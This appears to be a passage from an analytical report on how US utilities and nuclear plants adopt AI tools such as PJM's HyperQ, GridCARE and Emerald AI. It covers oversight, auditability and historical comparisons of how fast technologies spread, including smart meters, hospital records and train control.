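Owners have little reason to want AI in protection systems, so the lack of applications doesn't prove that regulation is keeping it out. Comparing a reading with a limit takes a few lines of conventional code, which engineers can check far more thoroughly than a trained network. Using four copies of the same network would also create a severe common-cause problem, since nobody can list in advance all the inputs it would get wrong.

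AI could enter a plant more easily through the non-safety controls. Duke converted Oconee's turbine and control-rod drives to digital equipment years before its protection system. A company could argue that an AI controller, like that equipment, is acceptable because an independent system can still shut the reactor down. That argument would be weaker if the AI could cause faults that the protection system's designers had not considered.

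The NRC has been careful about its own use of AI. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, told FedScoop (2026) that adopting AI too fast "would actually set us back". Even so, the agency held a talk in September 2025 on using AI to review requests to raise reactors' output. If such tools work, they could shorten long reviews like Limerick's.

### How a document tool could affect safety

A document search tool can affect reactor safety without controlling any equipment, because the people who maintain the protection system work from documents. A technician might ask for the calibration limit of a pressure sensor and get a figure from a superseded procedure. Using that figure on all four channels would cause a common-cause failure, however well the engineers had separated them. Wrong settings already cause similar problems with grid relays.

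Plant staff can catch such mistakes by checking an answer against the approved procedure, having a second person verify the work, and testing the equipment afterwards. These checks are better at finding a wrong number than a missing document. If an engineer asks whether a valve has failed before and the tool overlooks the relevant report, nothing looks wrong, and the engineer may approve a repair that has already failed once. But people using older search software miss reports too, and a better tool could reduce errors. Determining whether the new tool prevents more errors than it causes would require comparing error rates under both methods, not just measuring time saved.

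The risk grows when a tool helps make a judgement. A federal rule, 50.59, lets a plant's owner make changes that meet set criteria without asking the NRC first. In September 2025 Nuclearn, a company that sells AI to the nuclear industry, gave a talk at the NRC's workshop on how AI was transforming the work of checking changes against these criteria. If a model wrongly classed a change as minor and a hurried engineer agreed, the change would not get the kind of review that Limerick's did.

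The NRC might still find the mistake later, through an inspection or a report of an equipment failure. It is studying the use of language models to classify such reports, with experts checking the results. If plants and their regulator rely on similar models, both could miss the same problem.

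## Machine learning and generative AI: what utilities use now and for what

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every way they use AI. They had 60 days to respond and must report again every six months. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes the order as one of the first of its kind in the country. The commission issued it because it knew of several AI systems at New York utilities but considered their "actual extent and scope" unclear.

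### What New York wants to know

The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to meet objectives set by people. This definition is broad enough to include the neural networks that forecast demand in the 1990s and, arguably, the software on Xcel's lines that decides which switches to open to isolate a fault. But utilities also have to state what kind of model each system uses, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, so the commission should be able to tell a thirty-year-old forecasting method from a new chatbot.

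The commission's list of risks, which Utility Dive quotes, includes misconfiguration, a familiar problem for utilities because wrong settings are the leading cause of unnecessary trips by protective relays. Utilities have much less experience with another risk on the list, hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model can present as fact. The list also includes bias, poor transparency, loss of privacy, cyber-attack and "functional brittleness", which presumably means that a system works well until conditions change.

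Regulators already knew of some uses. New York utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity use, and the state-owned New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data when managing trees near its lines. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI in customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find equipment problems early. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) gives a similar list. As described, none of these systems operates equipment.

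The commission will compare each company's policies with accepted frameworks for governing AI, but its order doesn't forbid anything or require approval in advance. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, therefore calls the inquiry an audit. Minnesota's commission, in contrast, examined Xcel's fault-isolating software before the company could charge customers for it, and twice said no. A utility can probably pay for many AI tools out of its ordinary operating budget, without a separate application, so regulators may hear of a tool only after staff have started using it.

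### Current uses, by level of authority

The table lists some uses that companies and regulators described in 2025 and 2026, sorted by how much authority the software has. Several are still plans or tests.

| Level of use | Example | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | PJM's HyperQ, which checks applications to connect power plants | In use since spring 2026 |
| Office work | Drafting documents at Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility | Being introduced |
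| Planning | GridCARE's search for spare grid capacity, at Portland General Electric and National Grid | In use, with few published results |
| Planning | Google's weather forecasts as an input to Santee Cooper's demand forecasts | Being introduced |
| Advice to operators | Predictions of how long an outage will last | In use at some utilities |
| Unattended control | Emerald AI's software, which reduces a data centre's demand when a utility asks | Demonstrations, on customers' equipment |

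Most of the newer generative tools are in the first two levels, while older machine learning extends somewhat beyond them. In a personal opinion article for Utility Dive, Dominion Energy engineer Sean Burri reports that models trained on utilities' records have predicted how long outages last better than simpler statistical methods. Dispatchers can use the predictions to decide which repairs to do first, and customers get a more realistic estimate of when their power will return.

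Using AI to manage trees near power lines is harder to classify. Software that combines AI with satellite images can identify stretches of line where trees are a high risk, and the utility uses the results to plan its trimming. This counts as planning because a crew still visits the site. But if the software misses a dangerous tree, there may be no crew visit to catch the mistake.

### PJM: checking applications to connect power plants

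A company that wants to connect a new power plant to PJM's grid has to submit an application, pay deposits and prove it has rights to the land. PJM then studies how the plant would affect the network. Some applications run to 6,000 pages, according to Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*. They contain technical drawings and formalities such as a company letterhead or a signature in ink.

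PJM announced in April 2025 that it would work on the problem with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company (PJM, 2025). The resulting tool, HyperQ, reads the application files and flags passages that need closer review. By late April 2026 it was already helping with reviews, as PJM (2026) reported when the application window closed. Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, adds in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that HyperQ assesses the proof of land rights and identifies possible deficiencies, leaving staff more time for other work.

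HyperQ went from announcement to use in about a year. PJM took almost four years to switch to hourly line ratings, which depended on data from dozens of line owners, whereas HyperQ uses files that applicants already submit.

The benefit is still uncertain. Latitude Media reports that HyperQ does in minutes what normally takes weeks, but Google paid for that article. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and Duke Energy have had success with AI in parts of the connection process. PJM is more cautious in its August 2026 press release, *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle*, where it promises to evaluate the tool throughout the current round of studies, due to finish in 2028.

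HyperQ could save only a limited amount of time, however fast it read applications. The application window closed on 27 April with 811 applications, and on 3 August PJM announced that 715 had qualified. Those 14 weeks included checking deposits and technical information as well as reading documents. Projects then enter a process designed to last one to two years, so applicants would still have had most of their wait ahead of them even if HyperQ had eliminated the whole 14 weeks. PJM also has 51 gigawatts of generation with signed agreements, much of which developers are not building or are building slowly because of problems such as state permits and supply chains.

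Automating the engineering study could save more. FERC commissioner David Rosner told grid operators that MISO had taken two years to study one large group of projects by hand, and that Pearl Street's software reproduced the study in 10 days with largely similar results (Utility Dive). This was an unusually good test because engineers could compare the software's answers with a finished study. But the 10 days may understate the time a new study would take, since the data and assumptions were already in place. Rosner was also writing about automation software, which doesn't necessarily use machine learning.

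If HyperQ wrongly flags a document, staff can read it and move on. A missed defect is worse, because a project without secure land could take up engineers' time and distort the studies of neighbouring projects. PJM could estimate how often HyperQ misses defects by having staff read a random sample of the documents it didn't flag.

### GridCARE: finding room for data centres

Before a utility connects a large customer, its planners check whether the grid could supply that customer under the worst conditions of the year. GridCARE, a Californian start-up, looks for places where those conditions are rare and the customer could use less power while they last.

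Suppose a substation can supply 500 megawatts. Existing demand reaches 480 megawatts on ten days a year and never exceeds 400 on the others. A data centre that always draws full power from the grid can have only 20 megawatts. If it agrees to draw only 20 megawatts on those ten days, perhaps by using batteries or its own generators, it can have 100 megawatts for the rest of the year without anyone building a new line.

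GridCARE's software uses detailed models of hourly demand and simulations of the grid to find the conditions under which equipment would reach its limits. It then suggests remedies such as batteries. The utility decides whether to connect a customer and on what terms. At Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, the tools helped the company and data centres work out operating conditions for their service agreements.

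In October 2025, Portland General Electric announced that this work had freed up more than 80 megawatts for data centres to connect in 2026. That was less than 3 per cent of the utility's active requests from data centres, which totalled about 3,000 megawatts at the time. The figure is also a planning result, and confirming it would take evidence that data centres have connected and that they reduce their demand when they are supposed to.

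National Grid announced a similar arrangement for New York in March 2026. The two companies said it might cut the wait for a connection from several years to as little as six to twelve months, but they named no customers. By September the state's regulators described the system as deployed, which could mean that planners use it every day or that they have run it on one part of the network.

It isn't clear what kind of AI GridCARE's product uses. In its announcement, GridCARE described generative AI that sifts through "quadrillions" of operating scenarios, while a National Grid executive called the tools "physics-based". GridCARE's chief executive, Amit Narayan, had earlier told Utility Dive that the company was taking tools "in use for many years" and applying them to grid planning. Each description could be true of a different part of the product. New York's question about model types may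 produce a definite answer.

A planning tool's mistake can go unnoticed for years. If the software in the example misses an eleventh day of high demand, the utility may find out only when the substation is overloaded and the data centre already has a contract to keep running.

Exelon is adopting another planning tool, made by Continuum Industries, that compares possible routes for new power lines. Exelon's investment fund first had contact with Continuum in December 2025. In September 2026, the fund announced that it had bought a minority stake, and Continuum said its software would be deployed across Exelon's utilities. Nine months is very fast for a group that was still extending its distribution management system in February. But announcing a deployment is an early step, and Exelon now has a small financial interest in the product's success.

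### Santee Cooper: new weather forecasts for an old task

Utilities have used neural networks to forecast demand since the 1990s. Santee Cooper, a utility owned by the state of South Carolina, is now changing the weather forecast it uses to predict demand. In September 2026 it announced that it was working with Google to use WeatherNext 2, which gives the probabilities of different weather conditions up to 15 days ahead.

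Conventional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. Google's WeatherNext 2 instead predicts the weather from patterns it has learned. Raiford Smith, who runs Google Cloud's energy business, said that physics-based forecasts do well for 24 to 48 hours and then become much less accurate. Because Smith's company sells WeatherNext 2, the utility would do better to compare both kinds of forecast with its own records. Google is also helping to build a version that accounts for two local lakes large enough to affect the weather around them.

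Tami Wilson, the utility's chief financial officer, said that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can mean a difference of about 100 megawatts in demand, and that replacing that much power in an emergency can cost up to $100,000 an hour. That is $1,000 per megawatt-hour, many times the running cost of an ordinary power plant. Wilson hopes to save millions of dollars a year. At the highest price, the new forecast would have to prevent ten hours of emergency buying to save each million. That seems possible in a year with several bad cold spells, but the savings are still a prediction, and the utility has only just started.

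As in the 1990s, the utility can at least score each forecast within days and compare the new method with the old one.

Santee Cooper's other plans are harder to judge. It is buying several hundred licences for Google's Gemini Enterprise and will use the tools in its financial planning, including the scenarios behind a $10 billion grid expansion budget. Generative AI will write first drafts. The utility also intends to use AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to "execute multi-step processes autonomously", a description that would cover both filing invoices and buying power. Wilson said that people would remain accountable and continue to manage risk, but the company declined to tell Utility Dive which processes it meant or what the software would cost.

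### How close AI is to operating equipment

None of these tools lets a large AI model operate grid equipment without a person's approval. PJM rules that out for now. Khan wrote in October 2026 that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. The uses Khan lists as promising include planning outages, checking whether power plants follow instructions, predicting when equipment will wear out and training operators, all of which would inform people's decisions.

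Some utilities may have gone further than this, since companies choose what to announce. New York's regulators ordered their inventory because they had learned so little from announcements. Santee Cooper, for example, has talked publicly about autonomy without disclosing what its agents are allowed to do.

Emerald AI's software reduces a data centre's power use when a utility asks for less demand. It works out how the data centre can comply, and may slow or pause the training of AI models or send users' queries to a data centre in another region. In a British test, the software cut an AI workload's power use by over a third in less than a minute. In Oregon, it cut a data centre's power use by 20 per cent in response to signals from Portland General Electric during simulated weather emergencies.

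Emerald AI describes its product as a layer between the utility and the data centre that doesn't directly control either one's operations. But a power reduction takes less than a minute, which leaves people little time to approve each step. They keep control by setting limits in advance, as they do with protective relays. The utility sets the largest reduction it may request, how often it may ask and how much notice it must give. The data centre sets a minimum power level to protect critical work.

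Some utilities want a backup that doesn't depend on the software. Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility about to test the system, insists that any data centre wanting a faster connection let the utility open the circuit breaker itself. This resembles the independent protection system at a nuclear plant. But Anuja Ratnayake, who leads EPRI's work on flexible data centres, warned that a sudden stop could damage expensive computers, and that a very large data centre disconnecting all at once would create problems for the rest of the grid.

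These are demonstrations, mostly with simulated emergencies. The partners planned to open a 96-megawatt data centre in Virginia in late 2026 to test the approach at a larger scale. The equipment also belongs to customers. If the program pauses the wrong job, a computation finishes late, whereas a wrong switching command on the grid can endanger a line crew.

The California Senate's *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would require electric and gas utilities to let qualified staff override automated decisions. It would also require a licensed engineer to oversee any system used for an "engineering decision". Such a rule would help most where the engineer has time to examine each case. MISO's staff, by contrast, can override their scheduling software but don't have time to check all its choices.

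### Why the adoption figures disagree

The share of utilities that use AI is hard to measure. EXL, a company that sells data and AI services, asked utilities to compare themselves with their competitors, and 76 per cent thought they were ahead. EXL's own assessment put only 16 per cent in its group of leaders. If the companies surveyed were typical, and "ahead" means ahead of the median company, at most half of them could be right. Many utilities have no direct competitors, so they may also have compared themselves with quite different companies. EXL's stricter rating isn't neutral either, because EXL benefits when its customers believe they are behind.

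The Census Bureau asks American businesses about their own use of AI, and about a quarter say they use it, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). This is a much better guide to the economy as a whole than EXL's figures, but the two measure different things. A company can use AI every day and still be behind its competitors, or be ahead of them because the others use none.

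Adoption rates also depend on whether one counts companies or customers. Suppose an industry has 3,000 companies, and the 50 largest serve half of all customers. If only those 50 use AI, the adoption rate is below 2 per cent by company but 50 per cent by customer. American electricity has a similar structure, with a few dozen large utilities and many small ones. A survey that reaches mostly large companies will therefore find far more adoption than one that weights all companies equally, even if everybody answers honestly.

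The Conference Board, a business research group, found in 2025 that more than 70 per cent of S&P 500 companies listed AI as a material risk in their public filings, up from 12 per cent in 2023. The increase shows how quickly boards and lawyers began to pay attention to AI, but not how much of the companies' work depends on it, since a firm may disclose a risk because its competitors or suppliers use the technology.

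The share of utilities that use AI depends heavily on how AI is defined. Under New York's definition, a utility with any software that predicts demand would probably count as a user, which would bring the share close to 100 per cent among large utilities. The share would be lower if only generative AI in daily use counted, and it might be zero if only unattended control by a large AI model did. A forecast of how fast AI will enter critical infrastructure needs to specify which kind of use it means.

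### From a successful test to daily use

AI tools can be ready long before utilities are ready to use them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking AI's Grid Modernization Potential* rates nearly half of the grid applications in a 2024 Department of Energy report as high-impact and ready to deploy. But in August 2026, panellists from Duke Energy and ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, were discussing how to get beyond the pilot stage. *Operationalizing Gen AI* (2026), the Utility Analytics Institute's summary of the event, says that moving from a successful test to lasting use is still a significant challenge.

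Burri's article draws on experience in IT at Dominion to describe three obstacles to using AI at utilities. Many utilities keep separate databases for operations, maintenance and customer service, so a model has access to only part of the company's data. Some control systems are decades old and can't handle the rapid flow of data that newer analysis needs. And staff used to manual control may distrust a machine's recommendation, particularly if it comes without a reason. For example, engineers may ignore a model's prediction that a repair will take 45 minutes instead of 60 if they can't see the basis for it.

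Xcel and the owners of synchrophasors had much the same difficulties before generative AI existed. A better model doesn't merge two databases or replace an old control system. But it might help with that work, because generative AI can also organise a company's records.

A British company has been testing a generative AI system that would sort old equipment records, find gaps in them and help to fill the gaps, partly with synthetic data, meaning values generated by a program rather than measured. In February 2026 the energy regulator Ofgem met the company, its technology partner and independent experts to examine the pilot, which is the subject of Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab February 2026* (2026). The system could save years of work. But if an engineer later mistakes a generated value for a measured one, the error could enter a line rating or a relay setting, where even reliable software would act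 on it. Every generated value would at least need a permanent label in the records.

Regulators also discourage some purchases. Colman (2026) reports in *AI could make power grid more efficient* that advocates of new grid tools complain that years of rejections have made utilities reluctant to pursue them. Minnesota's refusals of Xcel's fault-isolating software fit this complaint, but Xcel hadn't quantified the savings, and many AI projects today couldn't quantify theirs either. For example, PJM is still evaluating HyperQ, and Santee Cooper only hopes for savings.

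### Reconstructing what an AI system did

Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* that uneven or unauditable results are holding back wider use of AI. An expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why".

Suppose an AI tool ranks a utility's transformers for replacement, and one near the bottom of the list fails. To find out what went wrong, investigators need the tool's instructions and the inspection reports exactly as they were when the tool read them. They also need to know which version of the model was running, what other programs it used, and who approved the list. They can't rely on running the tool again, because the vendor may have updated the model, someone may have corrected the reports, and a generative model can give different answers to the same question.

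Most of this is record-keeping, which the power industry already does on a large scale for hourly line ratings. A utility could store an AI tool's inputs and actions similarly if the vendor built the product to record them.

The reason for a decision is much harder to recover. A contributor to Energy Central, a website for the power industry, compares two ways of watching a computer network for intruders. A conventional program raises an alert because traffic on a certain port exceeded a certain threshold, which fully explains the alert. A machine learning program may raise an alert because of a slight change in many measurements at once, none of which looks suspicious alone. If it misses an intruder, there may be no alert to explain. A language model can give a reason for its answer, but that reason may not be what produced the answer.

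Utilities have until October 2028 to comply with CIP-015-1, a grid security standard that requires them to document how they detect and evaluate unusual activity on their networks. That is less than two years away, and Xcel needed six years to bring in a control system. The standard doesn't favour any technology. An opinion article in Utility Dive advises utilities to ask vendors, before signing a contract, whether they can produce a complete audit trail for any decision from the past three years. It argues that purchases made in 2026 will determine which utilities are ready.

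The lack of a record slows adoption only when somebody will ask for one. Auditors will ask about network monitoring, but nobody routinely asks how an AI tool drafted a memo or sorted a file. In a 2026 survey of 1,889 organisations in 60 industries by Netwrix, 41 per cent let AI agents access sensitive data and perform vital tasks, and about three-quarters were not fully overseeing what their AI accounts did. Netwrix sells identity security, so it profits from such worries, and it didn't report utilities separately. Still, the two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least some of these organisations must have given agents important work without fully overseeing it.

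## What the cases have in common and how far they apply to other sectors

The AI tools that utilities are now installing are too new for anyone to know how long they will take to spread, so a forecast has to rely on older technologies. The table compares the main ones and one AI tool. "Unknown" means no reliable figure seems to exist.

| Technology | Year available | Majority use, or latest share | Level of use | What moved it | What held it back |
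|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart meters | Unknown; 4.7% of meters by 2007 | 2017 | Office work | Federal grants, cheaper meter reading | Older meters that still worked, refusals by commissions |
| Grid sensors in control rooms | Before 2009 | Unknown | Advice to operators | The 2003 blackout, federal grants | Unreliable data, training, missing procedures |
| Hourly line ratings | Decades before the 2021 order | One of six system operators in March 2026 | Advice to operators | Federal order | Late software, links to markets, no profit for line owners |
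| Neural-network demand forecasts | By 1995 | 35 utilities in 1998; share unknown | Planning | Measurable accuracy, shared research funding | Unknown |
| Mixed-integer scheduling | 1999, with a faster solver | Half of six system operators in 2009, all by 2015 | Advice, though staff can check few of its choices | Measured savings | Doubts about the savings |
| Digital relays | 1980s | By 2009, on generators and transmission lines | Unattended control | Self-monitoring, replacement of old relays | Long life of old relays |
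| Digital reactor protection | 2000, when the NRC approved a platform | Unknown; much of the fleet still had analogue controls in 2026 | Unattended control | Ageing controls, federal money at Limerick | Proof against shared faults, refuelling schedules |
| Xcel's control system for local lines | Unknown | Unknown for the industry; about six years at Xcel | Advice to operators | Poor view of the network beyond substations | Connections to ten other systems, testing, training |
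| AI document search at nuclear plants | 2024 | Unknown | Office work | Expected savings in staff time | Little, at Diablo Canyon |

Only smart meters, scheduling and relays have a date for when half the sector had adopted them. The starting dates are also imprecise. If one counts mixed-integer scheduling from 1989, when EPRI dismissed it as impractical, it took 20 years rather than ten for half the system operators to adopt it.

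### Authority, coordination and money

The cases only partly support the idea that utilities take longer to adopt software with more authority. The nuclear plants fit the pattern, since Diablo Canyon's staff were using a document search tool within months, while Oconee's first digital protection system took eight years. Hourly line ratings are the clearest exception. Most system operators missed the deadline for adopting them, even though operators can still overrule the ratings and several large companies had used similar ones safely for years. Digital relays are also an exception, because they trip lines without human approval, yet by 2006 utilities were choosing them for nearly all new purchases.

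Authority probably matters because it raises the standard of proof. A relay is easy to test, so it can meet a high standard with little effort. Oconee's protection system had a similarly narrow task, but its owner also had to deal with the risk of a shared fault.

The number of organisations that must change together explains more of the variation in the table. PJM replaced its scheduling method in less than two years but took almost four to change its line ratings, which involve much simpler mathematics and many more companies. Reactor protection fits this explanation worst, because Oconee's project involved one owner, one main supplier and one regulator. Xcel's control system took six years inside a single company, but Xcel had to connect it to ten existing systems, so the number of connections may be a better measure than the number of organisations.

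The third possible explanation, that delay depends mainly on who pays, fits only some of the cases. Federal grants sped up smart meters and grid sensors, and line owners who earned nothing from better ratings were slow to supply them. But the grid sensors also fit this explanation worst, because control rooms made only patchy use of them long after the grants had paid to install them. New York's grid operator doesn't fit it well either, because it expected new scheduling software to pay for itself in just over a year but planned to switch ten years after PJM.

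These explanations may apply at different stages. Money affects the decision to buy, connections determine much of the installation time, and authority sets the amount of testing. This account fits all nine cases, but three causes with flexible weights can fit almost any nine cases, so it needs evidence from elsewhere.

### Which utilities adopted new power stations first

*The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Rose and Joskow, 1990) examines whether a utility's size and ownership affected how soon it adopted new kinds of power station. The working paper (Rose and Joskow, 1988) covers 144 American utilities that built 1,091 fossil-fuel generating units between 1950 and 1980. Nearly all of these utilities were local monopolies, so differences in competition can't explain which ones adopted first.

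The new units used higher-pressure steam, which was expected to improve fuel efficiency by roughly 2 to 5 per cent. Utilities first built units at 2,400 pounds per square inch in 1953. In 1957 they added "supercritical" units, which operate above 3,206 pounds, where heated water turns directly into dry steam. This design was a more radical change, and its costs were harder to predict.

A large utility may adopt something early only because it buys equipment more often. Rose and Joskow imagine two utilities, both growing by 10 per cent a year, one with 1,000 megawatts of capacity and one with 100. If a new unit provides 100 megawatts, the large utility builds one next year, while the small one may not build for ten years. Even if both choose a new technology at their first opportunity, the large utility looks far more innovative.

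To separate opportunity from willingness, the economists split the chance of adoption in any year into two parts:

P(adopts) = P(builds a unit) × P(chooses the new technology, if it builds)

They estimated the second part from each utility's size, fuel costs and type of owner, and from the time since the technology appeared. They let the chance rise at first, as utilities learned about the technology, and then fall as problems or newer designs emerged.

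By 1980, 93 of the utilities (65 per cent) had built a unit with a steam pressure of 2,400 pounds per square inch. Larger utilities adopted the technology sooner, but allowing for how much more often they built units halved the effect of size. Extra size also stopped making a difference at about 8,500 to 10,000 megawatts, well above the average of 1,900. Utilities with expensive fuel adopted sooner, and investor-owned utilities adopted before municipal and cooperative ones. The effects of fuel price and ownership were clear only after correcting for how often utilities built. The 1988 version of the paper says the usual methods understated these effects by a factor of two to four, while Rose and Joskow's 1990 abstract says by as much as a factor of two.

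The rate of adoption was fairly steady from 1957. If it had been exactly constant, half the utilities would have had a 2,400-pound unit by about 1972, nearly twenty years after the first one. Similarly, utilities preferred the new type of relay long before they had replaced most of the old ones.

Supercritical units spread differently, with adoption accelerating in the late 1960s and almost stopping after 1975. They were the most common choice for new units by the early 1970s, but owners then found them unreliable and expensive to maintain. Adoption levelled off at 27 per cent, far below what a forecaster extrapolating from the late 1960s would have expected. AI adoption could stall in a similar way if serious problems appear only after several years of operation.

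The study's findings on company size don't always hold in other industries. Rose and Joskow cite research in which large banks were quicker to install cash machines, but large steel companies were slower to adopt a new type of furnace. A survey showing that big utilities lead in adopting AI would therefore be weak evidence that big hospitals or water companies do too.

### How long technologies take to reach a country

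In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies, including ships, railways, electricity, telephones, computers and medical scanners, in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. They found that countries adopted these technologies an average of 45 years after their invention.

Records rarely show exactly when a country began using a technology, so the economists inferred the date from how its use grew. Leaving out their adjustments for income, the method fits a curve of this form:

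ln(use) = a + bt + c ln(t − T)

Here t is the current year and T is the estimated year of adoption. The last term rises steeply just after T and then flattens. If growth is still slowing sharply, the country probably adopted the technology recently, and if the curve is nearly straight, it adopted long ago. For steam and motor ships, Comin and Hobijn's 2008 version estimates adoption in 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. An American inventor patented a steamboat design in 1788, so the American lag was 25 years.

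In that version, the average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18 per cent. The lag was 4.3 years shorter on average for a technology invented ten years later. These results are based on 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. The other estimates were either too imprecise or implausible, such as those that put adoption more than ten years before the invention.

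These lags can't be compared directly with the dates of majority use in the first table, because they measure when a technology arrived in a country, which may be decades before most people there used it. But if the technology affects the lag three times as much as the country does, a sector's reputation for slowness may also be a poor guide to how quickly it will adopt a particular tool.

An update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years. It shows how uneven the recent acceleration has been:

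| Technology | Starting date used | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Digital technologies spread much faster than energy equipment of about the same age, but part of the gap comes from how the starting dates are chosen. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell and electric cars from a prototype, but 4G from its commercial launch in Norway. Any measured lag for AI would also depend on the starting date, which could be that of a research result, the first product, or the first version reliable enough for a control room.

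### Hospital records after the 2009 subsidy

American hospitals offer a test of what money can do. The 2009 stimulus law, which also paid for smart meters, included payments to hospitals that adopted electronic health records. The federal figures in *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026) show how quickly the share of hospitals with such records rose:

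| Year | Hospitals with electronic records |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% |
| 2010 | 16% |
| 2012 | 44% |
| 2014 | 76% |
| 2016 | 88% |
| 2018 | 98% |
| 2024 | More than 99% |

Hospitals reached 76 per cent adoption in 2014, nine years before smart meters did. Doctors' offices were slower, at 51 per cent in 2014 and 91 per cent in 2024.

The government paid acute care hospitals about $21 billion to adopt electronic records, but researchers disagree about how much difference it made. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 hospitals that qualified for the payments with 851 that didn't, between 2008 and 2015 (Health Data Management, *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*). Once the payments began, yearly gains in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points at eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 at ineligible ones, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that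 paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). If both groups would have sped up equally without the payments, the subsidy added 7.8 points a year. That is a big assumption, because adoption was already rising faster at the eligible hospitals.

Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, found a smaller effect. Among independent hospitals, adoption rose from 48 per cent in 2008 to 77 per cent in 2011. They estimated that without the payments it would have reached 67 per cent in 2011 and 77 per cent by 2013, two years later than it did. Since most of the money went to hospitals that would have adopted anyway, each additional adoption cost $48 million.

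The two starting figures for 2008, 9 per cent and 48 per cent, differ mainly because the lower one counts only hospitals whose systems had a specified set of functions, while the higher one presumably includes simpler systems. The subsidy may have done more to spread full systems than to get hospitals to buy their first software, which would explain some of the disagreement about its effect. Either way, subsidies seem to have worked faster in hospitals than at utilities, but hospitals received about six times as much as the main smart grid programme paid out, and they didn't have to send crews to millions of homes.

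### Train braking after the 2008 mandate

Railways show that a legal order can get automatic control adopted. The law required positive train control, which automatically slows or stops a train if the driver exceeds a speed limit or is about to pass a stop signal. It counts as unattended control on the scale used for the grid, although it acts only when the driver hasn't.

As early as 1922, federal regulators ordered 49 railways to install automatic devices simpler than positive train control on about 5,000 miles of track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018). The national accident investigation agency recommended a study of automatic control in 1970, after a fatal collision, and put the technology on its "most wanted" list in 1990. But in 2004 the railway regulator found that its costs exceeded its direct safety benefits.

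On 12 September 2008, a commuter train hit a freight train at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. Investigators believed the driver had missed a red signal while texting. Thirty-four days later, the president signed a law requiring train control by the end of 2015 on the main passenger lines and on busy freight lines that carry certain toxic materials.

The railways missed the original deadline by five years. Two months before that deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress. A U.S. Department of Transportation statement about the 2018 deadline listed four of about 41 railways that had reported finishing. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system covered 99.6 per cent of the required route miles by 30 September 2020 and all 57,536 by 29 December, two days before the final deadline.

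Reyes (2018), the regulator's chief counsel, told Congress in *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* that the work was slow because a few overstretched vendors were serving all the railways and faults in their immature hardware and software took a long time to diagnose. Some commuter railways had needed years just to negotiate contracts. Railways also run trains on each other's tracks, so every locomotive had to work with the equipment of every company whose line it used. Railways had only recently begun testing this compatibility, and it was still a major obstacle in 2020, according to *Positive Train Control*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

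Power line owners and system operators had much the same problems with hourly line ratings as railroads had with positive train control, including late software, shared vendors and connections between companies. This is good evidence that coordination slows adoption outside electricity too. Money can't have been the railroads' only obstacle, since the Transportation Department provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans towards a cost of roughly $14 billion. The software's authority to override a train's driver doesn't seem to have been a major obstacle either, because Congress had ordered the system for that purpose.

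Full use came 12 years after the law and 50 years after the 1970 recommendation. For the first 38 of those years no one had to act, and then a crash led to the law within weeks. Slow adoption in the past therefore doesn't rule out a sudden requirement to use a technology, although meeting that requirement may still take years.

### Choosing a reference class for AI

Suppose a utility wants an AI system to recommend switching operations to its control-room staff. A forecaster could compare the system to grid sensors and expect adoption to take more than a decade, to hospital records and expect a few years, or to 4G and expect even less. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many groups, each with a different track record, and the data alone don't show which group to use.

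The cases also come from a skewed sample. Regulators and companies write the most about projects that are expensive, disputed or late, so an uneventful software purchase may leave no public record. That makes utilities look slower than they are. The sample also leaves out technologies that utilities considered and quietly dropped, and including them would make adoption look less certain. Comin and Hobijn's sample has a similar gap, because they chose major technologies that eventually spread widely. Most of the detailed cases are American, and other countries adopted digital reactor protection and some uses of grid sensors earlier.

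The table's nine rows may contain only about five independent tests. The same law provided grants for smart meters and grid sensors, the same six system operators account for both line ratings and scheduling, and one regulator oversees all the nuclear plants. Even if five independent technologies had all taken more than ten years, that would be weak evidence about a sixth. If the chance of taking that long were only 55 per cent, five slow cases in a row would occur about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

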